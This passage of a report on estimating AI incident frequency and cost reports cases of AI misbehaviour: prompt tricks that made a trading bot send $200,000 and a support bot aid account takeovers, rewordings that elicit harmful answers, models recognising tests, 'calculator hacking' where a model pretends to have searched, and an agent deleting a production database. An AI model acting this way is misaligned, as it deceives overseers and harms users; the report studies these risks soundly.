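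Suppose a database lists 20 cases in one year in which customer-service agents wrongly paid out money. If companies ran 10,000 such agents and half of all incidents reached the news, the frequency was 0.004 incidents per agent per year. If they ran 1,000 agents and 1% of incidents reached the news, it was 2 per agent per year. The second frequency is 500 times the first, but both are consistent with the same 20 cases. The incident databases don't record how many agents were running or what share of incidents reached the news.

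The count can also rise even as AI systems become more reliable. Hinton, citing the Allianz report, puts the MIT tracker's yearly totals at 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The rise could come from more use of AI, more interest from journalists or more failures per use. Totals for past years can also change. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest a local broadcaster had reported in October 2022.

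Editors' choices affect the numbers too. By Atherton's count, the database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, where reports of manipulated media around the election had prompted Atherton to search local news for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The search was still useful because it preserved cases that media outside Kosovo had mostly ignored. That neglect also suggests that many cases from other countries are missing.

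RiskNet is larger but still has this problem, because about two thirds of its event reports come from one licensed collection of Chinese news. Counting reports instead of incidents would distort the totals further, because 30% of the clusters contain a single report and the largest contains 151. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating the counts as a full measure of AI harm.

Many incidents come to light only when someone looks for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test with too few safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Searching raised the number of known incidents without changing how many had occurred.

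New rules will probably have a similar effect. When Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) appeared, the United States had systems for aviation and medical devices but no central database of AI incidents. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. If the process works, counts for 2027 will include incidents that would have stayed private in 2025, so a trend line across the change will be misleading.

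### Lawsuits, company filings and insurance claims

Lawsuits are another possible source besides news. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the research institute RAND, compared incidents with lawsuits. Hinton (2026) gives the results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 generative-AI lawsuits in a separate litigation database, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

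A company would therefore put deepfakes first if it ranked its risks by incidents, and copyright first if it ranked them by lawsuits. Neither ranking suits the retailer, which does not train models and is worried about its own agent. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that companies that only deploy AI barely appear in these data. RAND also cautions that many of the recorded incidents are still unconfirmed.

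The 84% depends on how RAND defined its category. The MIT tracker, which classifies incidents from the same database, puts only 196 of 1,498 under misinformation, and that total is not limited to incidents involving generative AI. RAND's category must be much wider, and probably includes many deepfake scams that MIT puts under malicious actors. A firm that used either share in its register would also need to use that category's definition.

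Chincholikar and Chawla looked for AI incidents in the reports that listed companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 and were able to match 307 of them to 21 companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

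| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row is 0.4% to 3.3%. Most of the general language was loosely related at best, since only 84 of the 278 cases matched both the technology and the kind of harm. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found no missed disclosures.

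The companies may not have broken any rule. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the researchers rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity. But companies disclosed the event or its legal consequences for only two of the 42 severe incidents. An analyst who counted AI incidents from these filings would miss nearly all the incidents that the press had already reported. The study started from incidents that had become public, so it cannot show how many more the companies knew about.

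Insurance claims data probably misses many AI losses, though it ought to be a better source because each claim involves a loss that somebody wanted to recover. AI ranks second in Allianz's annual ranking of business risks but is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz attributes this mainly to labels, because insurers file many AI losses under cyber insurance, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers managers sued over their decisions. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so an investigator may not learn that AI was involved.

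Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". This is an informed judgement rather than a count, because most insurers cannot yet track AI claims. Unrecorded losses could explain the gap between managers' worry and the claims, but so could managers overestimating the risk, and the present data cannot show which explanation is right. Allianz is developing a way to label claims by cause across all kinds of policy, which would do for insurers what the "AI/ML" flag in the ORX taxonomy does for banks.

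### Dividing incidents by usage

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven, and in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for the most capable AI models. They examined whether incidents were growing as fast as use, without trying to estimate an absolute rate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

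Their incident index combines four series:

- generative-AI cases in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's figures for user notices, content moderation and reports to a US child-protection centre
- Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports to the same centre
- lawsuits over generative AI

The usage index combines monthly users of Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending gets double weight because the other four series mostly reflect consumers. The researchers divided each series by its 2023 value, where they had one, and averaged the results.

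By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80%. The researchers repeated the calculation leaving out each series in turn, then each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures, which have little data for 2023.

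Single pairs of series give very different amounts of improvement:

| Incidents | Usage | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Final ratio (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Business spending | 2023–2025 | About 2 times | 25 times | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Business spending | 2023–2025 | About 3 times | 25 times | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

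Only the last row takes both figures from the same company. Its ratio barely fell, though it covers just one year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was getting better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement.

The researchers acknowledge other biases. Greater public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, but journalists may lose interest in failures that have become routine. The researchers suspect that the second effect is much stronger, in which case the index exaggerates the improvement. The companies' figures bias the index in the opposite direction because they include harms that the companies prevented, such as content they took down. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. Reasoning models inflate usage, the ratio's denominator, because they process far more text for small gains in performance.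 The trend also rests on three yearly points, and some of the 2023 values are missing.

Leaving out one or two series shows that the result doesn't depend on any single source, but it can't detect a bias that most of the sources share. If the share of incidents that anyone recorded had fallen by 80% in two years, that would explain the result without any change in the true rate. A fall that large seems unlikely, so the true rate probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

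Even an exact index would not help the retailer choose between 3.7% and 11%. Every series starts at 1 in 2023, so the index shows only relative change, and it mostly describes consumer chatbots. Incidents in these figures almost quadrupled even though the rate fell, because use grew faster than the rate fell. If the retailer's conversations doubled while the agent's failure rate fell by a third, the retailer would have a third more failures.

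### What the databases are good for

In a note on the AI Incident Database, its founder credits much of aviation's safety record to routinely analysing and archiving past accidents. An archive can be useful in this way even if it doesn't show how often failures happen, because one well-described case can show that a failure is possible and how it happens.

The retailer could start with the 11 entries that Atherton groups under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, a user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, Meta's support bot reportedly helped attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts. Similarly, a customer might disguise an instruction so that a refund agent's filters miss it, or a thief might take over a customer's account and ask for refunds there. The description "AI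 agent issues improper refunds" includes neither method, and the two need different safeguards.

Others have already grouped cases by how the harm came about. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI deployment leads to harm. RAND named six root causes, including model error, security vulnerabilities and bad governance. A firm can compare its register with such a list in an afternoon and see which causes have no entry.

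A firm can also use old cases to test its register's definitions. Two employees could review the same 30 incidents separately, decide which would count if they happened at the firm, and file them under the register's headings. A case that fits no heading suggests a gap in the register. Where the two disagree, the wording is too vague to support a count, and the firm can correct it before anyone estimates a probability. The retailer would have to decide whether a refund to a thief counts as the agent's error, and whether 3,000 overpayments in one weekend are one incident. After writing down its answers, it can count improper refunds in its own records, and it also knows how many conversations the agent handled.

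## Estimating how often one AI system will fail

After deciding what counts as an improper refund, the retailer still has to find out how often its agent pays one. The second premise behind its refusal was that it could estimate this frequency. It can look for evidence in tests, expert opinion and the agent's records.

### Per conversation or per year

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify which event the probability refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare this ambiguity to that of a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. Similarly, an AI system can be very unlikely to cause harm in one interaction but likely to cause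 harm at some point in the year.

If every conversation has the same probability *p* of failure, and failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer's agent handles 2 million conversations a year, which gives these results:

| Probability of failure per conversation | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one in the year |
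|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 53 million | 0.04 | 3.7% |

The last row corresponds to the retailer's register. If each $4.2 million episode starts in a single conversation, an entry of 3.7% a year implies that one conversation in 53 million starts such an episode.

When the evidence leaves a range of estimates, Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can use the upper end, deliberately overestimating the risk, or the lower end, to avoid unnecessary regulation. More statistics will not settle this choice, which is about how cautious to be. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation suits it. If a company treats a harm it has never observed as having probability zero, it has a reason to collect as little data as possible. They recommend asking for estimates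 under several interpretations. For a risk register, this would mean stating which end of the range the decision relies on.

### The rule of three

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 3,000 conversations and finds no improper refunds. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, because a system that fails once in 10,000 conversations would usually pass this test.

To find out how high the rate could be, call it *p* again. The probability of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

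(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1% per conversation. At 2 million conversations a year, there could therefore be up to 2,000 improper refunds. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a clean result would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%.

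To show that the agent fails less than once a year, the retailer would need an upper bound of 1 in 2 million on its failure rate, which takes about 6 million tests without a failure. To support the register's 3.7%, it would need about 159 million such tests, or roughly 80 years of conversations. If each test cost five cents to run and check, 6 million would cost $300,000, while the safeguard the retailer refused costs $120,000 a year.

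A single failure raises the bound. One failure in 3,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 0.16%, or some 3,200 failures a year.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to the sets of prompts that AI developers use for safety tests. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers to one in 1,000 such prompts would have a 59% chance of completing the test without a failure. To reduce that chance below 5%, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

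But Kaur also argues against dismissing such tests, because they work well for common failures. At a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to meet the same standard. The retailer's 3,000 clean tests can also help distinguish between some failure rates. An agent that fails once in 2,000 conversations is about 4.5 times as likely to produce that result as one that fails once in 1,000. But the result is almost equally likely from an agent that fails once in 2 million conversations and one that fails once in 1 million, so it gives the retailer almost no evidence about which of those rates is correct.

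### Three assumptions behind the bound

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical guarantees for AI agents, warns that such guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the result.

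Tests are often not independent because people write them in families of similar cases. If the retailer's staff write 300 customer requests and have a program reword each one ten times, an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.19%, or 3,800 failures a year. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

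Published results often lack the information needed for any such correction. Kaur gives the example of the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that counted as harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% without a denominator does not establish that there were no failures, since the developer may have rounded.

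Tests are representative if they resemble the conversations the agent will have. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur notes that the tests may still be close to what attackers send, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this against. A launch in a new country or a holiday rush could bring the retailer requests unlike any in the test.

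The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of the real conversations.

Attackers violate the assumption more thoroughly, because they look for inputs on which the system fails. A small change of wording can be enough to cause a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the systems being tested. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving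 a harmful answer, but for one rewording of that request the estimate was 19%. A thief who finds a wording that gets the system to grant improper refunds will use it again and may share it, so the failure rate among ordinary customers is a poor guide to the rate among thieves.

Testing by skilled attackers helps, but Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt builds on the last. To get a second trial, the retailer would have to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

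The last assumption fails whenever someone changes the system. The retailer's staff may edit the agent's instructions, or its supplier may replace the model. Even a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests goes back to zero after each change. In practice, most of the old evidence may still apply, but the rule of three gives no way to estimate how much.

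### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

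Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Statistical models can project how a program's reliability improves as programmers find and fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from a real program and found that programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before it was reliable enough. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the common bugs show up first and the rare ones remain.

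Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose that an observer starts with no useful belief about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

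*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Similarly, after 3,000 tests without an improper refund, the retailer's system has a 50% chance of handling another 3,000 conversations without one, which is about 13 hours of business. The probability of a whole year without an improper refund would be 3,000 / 2,003,000, or 0.15%.

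The retailer may reasonably object that it has some prior knowledge, because the agent has spending limits and its supplier tested the model. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but show that it would have to supply most of that confidence. An observer who has tested a system for only a thousand hours can be confident of a million hours of operation only if they essentially believed in the million hours from the start.

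Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the argument after about 20 years. They stood by it but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the tests themselves, especially how they determine whether an answer is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

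It is easier to run many tests on the retailer's agent than on an aircraft. The agent's conversations are separate and a computer can simulate many at once, so 6 million tests are possible. But someone, or another AI model, must then judge 6 million refunds. The rule of three assumes that every failure is detected, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses one improper refund in five.

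### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Several newer methods try to get more information from each test by using the randomness in a language model's answers. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful output. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced harmful output at least once.

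In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to make forecasts. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the results from 1,000 questions to predict the highest probability among 100,000. To do this, they transform each probability *p* into −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest transformed values should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to 100,000 questions.

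One test of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 900 questions estimated the highest failure probability among 90,000, and 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. A risk register needs the probability of at least one failure across all the questions, which is harder to forecast. With 1,000 test questions, the average error in forecasting it was 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 20.

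A forecast with an error this large can still be useful. If the method predicts 500 failures a year, the retailer knows that it has a problem even if the true number is 25. But the safeguard would pay for itself at a likelihood of 4.8%, and the register lists 3.7%. Such a forecast is too imprecise to distinguish between the two. The method also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues tried it on at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The result also depends heavily on which ten questions happened to score highest.

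Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each question with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition needed. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which gave harmful answers much more often. Then they weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If an answer was 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, it counted as one thousandth of a failure. This is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. It let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A retailer that rents its model from a supplier will not usually have them.

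*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating how likely each level of a behaviour is on a specified set of prompts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) covers the related task of finding likely examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can see what it would look like before release. With either approach, a company still needs to know what its customers will ask.

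Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model will misbehave by testing it on real ChatGPT conversations from before its release. They remove everything after a chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic and compare the results. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

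GPT-5.4 was the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The method did no better overall for this release than assuming that the old model's rates would continue, but it did better for most behaviours whose rate had changed by at least half. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real system.

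Before it changes its model, the retailer could use the same method by replaying past refund requests with payments switched off. It would need to simulate the order and payment systems well, because the OpenAI team found its largest errors where the test setting did not match the real one. The replay would still miss very rare failures. As the researchers say, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

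### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

A firm without such data may use a published benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, created AA-Omniscience to measure how often models make up facts. It penalises wrong answers, whereas most tests do not and so encourage models to guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

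The firm's reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give these rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

None of these numbers belongs in the likelihood column of a risk register. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets ten wrong and declines ten. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to ten of the 20 questions it did not get right. Another model answers 30 correctly, gets ten wrong and declines 60, so its rate is 14% even though it gave the same number of wrong answers. The questions are also deliberately difficult, while the retailer's customers mostly ask about orders that the agent can look up. And a wrong answer about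 an order does not always lead to an improper refund.

The rates do show how much can change with the model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, which suggests that a newer version is not always better on this measure. Settings may matter too, since Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort. A retailer that switches models should not assume that last year's frequency still holds, even if the agent's instructions have not changed.

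Some insurers want to use test scores, which Trout and colleagues call "quasi-actuarial data", in pricing. A benchmark is more useful to the retailer for choosing which models to test on its own refund requests.

### Asking experts

Where tests and records don't provide enough evidence, a firm has to rely on judgement. Structured elicitation collects that judgement with fewer of the usual distortions. The organiser defines the quantity exactly, for example "episodes in 2027 in which the refund agent pays out more than $1 million improperly". Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and writes down reasons. The group then discusses the reasons, and everyone revises their values in private so that they don't simply adopt the most senior person's first number. The organiser keeps the individual answers as well as the combined one.

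The simplest way to combine answers is to give everyone equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed an alternative that weights experts by their performance on additional questions from their field, to which the organiser knows, or will soon know, the answers. If an expert's percentiles are well calibrated, out of 20 true values about one should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the median, nine between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th.

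In an invented example, one expert gets counts of 1, 10, 8 and 1, and a second gets 6, 4, 4 and 6, with 12 of the 20 answers falling outside the second expert's ranges. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.97 for the first expert and about one in a million for the second. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that uselessly wide ranges don't earn a high score, and it usually drops experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The second expert would have almost no influence, whatever their job title.

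Good test questions are hard to find for AI incidents. The retailer could ask how many refunds staff reversed last month or how many customers contested a charge. An expert who answers those well has shown some skill at estimating refund figures, but not necessarily at estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. Calibration training is similarly limited. People give ranges for quantities they can check, see how often they miss, and learn to widen their ranges. This can reduce overconfidence without teaching them anything new about refund agents.

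Studies of much larger AI risks show how far informed people can disagree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among forecasters with excellent records, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The outcome is not yet known, so nobody can use the accuracy of these answers to decide which group to trust.

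In a 2025 study by the same institute, specialists put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The researchers checked this forecast by arranging the test, and found that an existing model already matched such a team.

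These questions have little to do with refunds, and a panel that knows the retailer's payment system would probably agree more closely. But if its members' middle estimates range from 0.5% to 15%, the register should show that range. An average of 3.7% would hide the disagreement, and whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on which estimate is right.

### What a firm's own logs can establish

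Logs record the exposure, and they come from the firm's real customers. How precise a frequency they give depends mainly on the number of failures found. If failures are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the 95% ranges are:

| Failures found | Range for the long-run average over the same exposure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The first row applies the rule of three again. After seeing ten failures, the firm knows the frequency to within about a factor of two, and after 100, to within about a fifth.

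But a log leaves out any failure that went unrecorded. Customers complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few complain when it pays them too much. The retailer should therefore have staff check a random sample of conversations instead of counting complaints. Suppose they check 3,000 and find 12 improper refunds. The rate is 0.4%, with a range of about 0.2% to 0.7%, or roughly 4,000 to 14,000 improper refunds a year. If staff miss some cases, these figures will be too low. The retailer can estimate how many they miss by having a second person check part of the sample.

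This works for frequent failures that a checker can recognise from the record, such as wrong delivery dates, small overpayments or requests the agent should have passed to a person. The retailer should keep separate counts for each version of the model and the instructions. Rates can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical change while a model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though updates to the instructions may explain part of this. Recent logs are therefore usually a better guide than a long average.

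Logs are much weaker evidence about fraud. They can show how often known tricks succeeded last year, but a new trick could multiply the rate within days. They are almost no help in estimating the frequency of the $4.2 million episode in the register, because two years without such an episode are compatible with a frequency of up to 1.5 a year, about 40 times the retailer's figure.

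## Estimating what an incident costs

The retailer's register puts the cost of an improper refund episode at $4.2 million. The third premise behind its refusal was that it could estimate this figure, the mean cost of such episodes. Suppose the finance team reached $4.2 million by adding these parts:

| Part | Amount | Evidence after an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds, less any money recovered | $900,000 | Payment records |
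| Investigation and repair | $150,000 | Invoices and timesheets |
| Legal costs | $250,000 | Lawyers' bills |
| Fines | $400,000 | A regulator's decision |
| Lost business | $1.5 million | A comparison with the sales expected otherwise |
| Reputation | $1 million | Judgement |

After an episode, the retailer could read the refunds and repairs from its own records within weeks, but they make up only a quarter of the total. Its records will also show legal costs and fines, though sometimes years later. The other $2.5 million never appears on an invoice. To measure lost business, the retailer would need to know what it would have sold without the episode, which nobody can observe.

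If the true cost of lost business and reputation could be anything from zero to twice the finance team's guess, an episode could cost between $1.7 million and $6.7 million. With the register's other figures unchanged, the safeguard pays for itself only if an episode costs more than about $5.4 million, so uncertainty in the guessed costs alone can change whether it is worth buying.

The finance team may also have counted some losses twice. A bad reputation costs a retailer money mainly because customers leave, and the figure for lost business already includes those losses. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* avoids this by counting reputational damage as part of lost business, along with downtime and the cost of replacing customers.

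The retailer can't expect its model supplier to pay for much of this. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that AI suppliers typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees. With that cap, a retailer that pays its supplier $200,000 a year could recover at most $200,000 of the $4.2 million.

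Firms that want to compare incidents need to record the same information about each one. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) describes a framework for this that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics drafted with HCLTech, a technology company. It covers AI incidents in the US financial sector and records each incident's type, causes, direct and indirect impacts, and details such as the kind of AI and the part of the business that used it. With such a record, an analyst could see whether a $50,000 loss at one bank and a $5 million loss at another both included lost customers. Firms still have to find the amounts themselves, and Oxford Economics had not yet tested the framework with people in the industry when it was published.

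### Known losses side by side

A firm that has had no serious incident can look at what incidents have cost others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, collects 31 public losses. They include the sums given below for Air Canada, the false citations and Knight Capital. The sums for Tesla and Anthropic come from Tufts Now.

| What went wrong | Case | Sum | Was AI the cause? |
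|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Air Canada's chatbot (2024) | C$812 | Yes |
| False information | Invented citations in a New York lawsuit (2023) | $5,000 | Partly |
| Bad automated trades | Zillow's home buying (2021) | $304 million | Partly |
| Bad automated trades | Knight Capital's share trading (2012) | Over $460 million | No |
| Deception | Trading bot tricked with Morse code (2026) | $200,000 | Yes |
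| Deception | Deepfake call to Arup (2024) | £20 million | As the criminals' tool |
| Fatal crash | Tesla's Autopilot (2025 verdict) | Over $240 million | Partly, according to the jury |
| Use of copyrighted books | Anthropic's settlement (2025) | $1.5 billion | No |

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The chatbot's answer clearly caused the loss, although the airline never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The total excludes the staff time Air Canada spent on the case and any bookings it lost because of the worldwide publicity.

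In the New York case, ChatGPT invented court decisions and two lawyers cited them without checking. The court fined the lawyers $5,000 for their own conduct, so the amount reflects the judge's view of that conduct and is weak evidence of what a false citation costs.

Zillow, an American property website, used price forecasts to buy homes to resell. In November 2021 it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and announced that it would stop buying. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, but its managers had used those forecasts to decide how many homes to buy. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost its money when it installed ordinary trading software incorrectly. No AI was involved, but the case resembles an AI failure because a machine acted wrongly at high speed.

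Deceiving a machine into sending money caused a loss of $200,000, while Arup lost more than 100 times as much when a person was deceived. Arup's loss belongs in a register of AI-related fraud, but it doesn't help a firm estimate the cost of a mistake by its own agent. The claim against Anthropic concerned how the company had obtained books for training its models. A retailer that rents a model has no comparable exposure, and would badly distort its estimate by including the $1.5 billion from that case in an average.

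The cost of an error can also vary widely with how often the system repeats it. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 10,000 customers and each had won the same award, the airline would have owed about C$8 million.

These cases became public because of a court ruling, a report to shareholders or an unusual story, so they are not a fair sample. Exact sums are especially scarce for firms that only use AI. Even the $200,000 that the trading bot sent away is a reported value in tokens, not an audited loss. In 2026, an AI agent destroyed the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Xu and colleagues cite the case, but give losses from such deletions and outages only as "tens of thousands" of dollars.

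### Why a typical incident is a poor guide to the average

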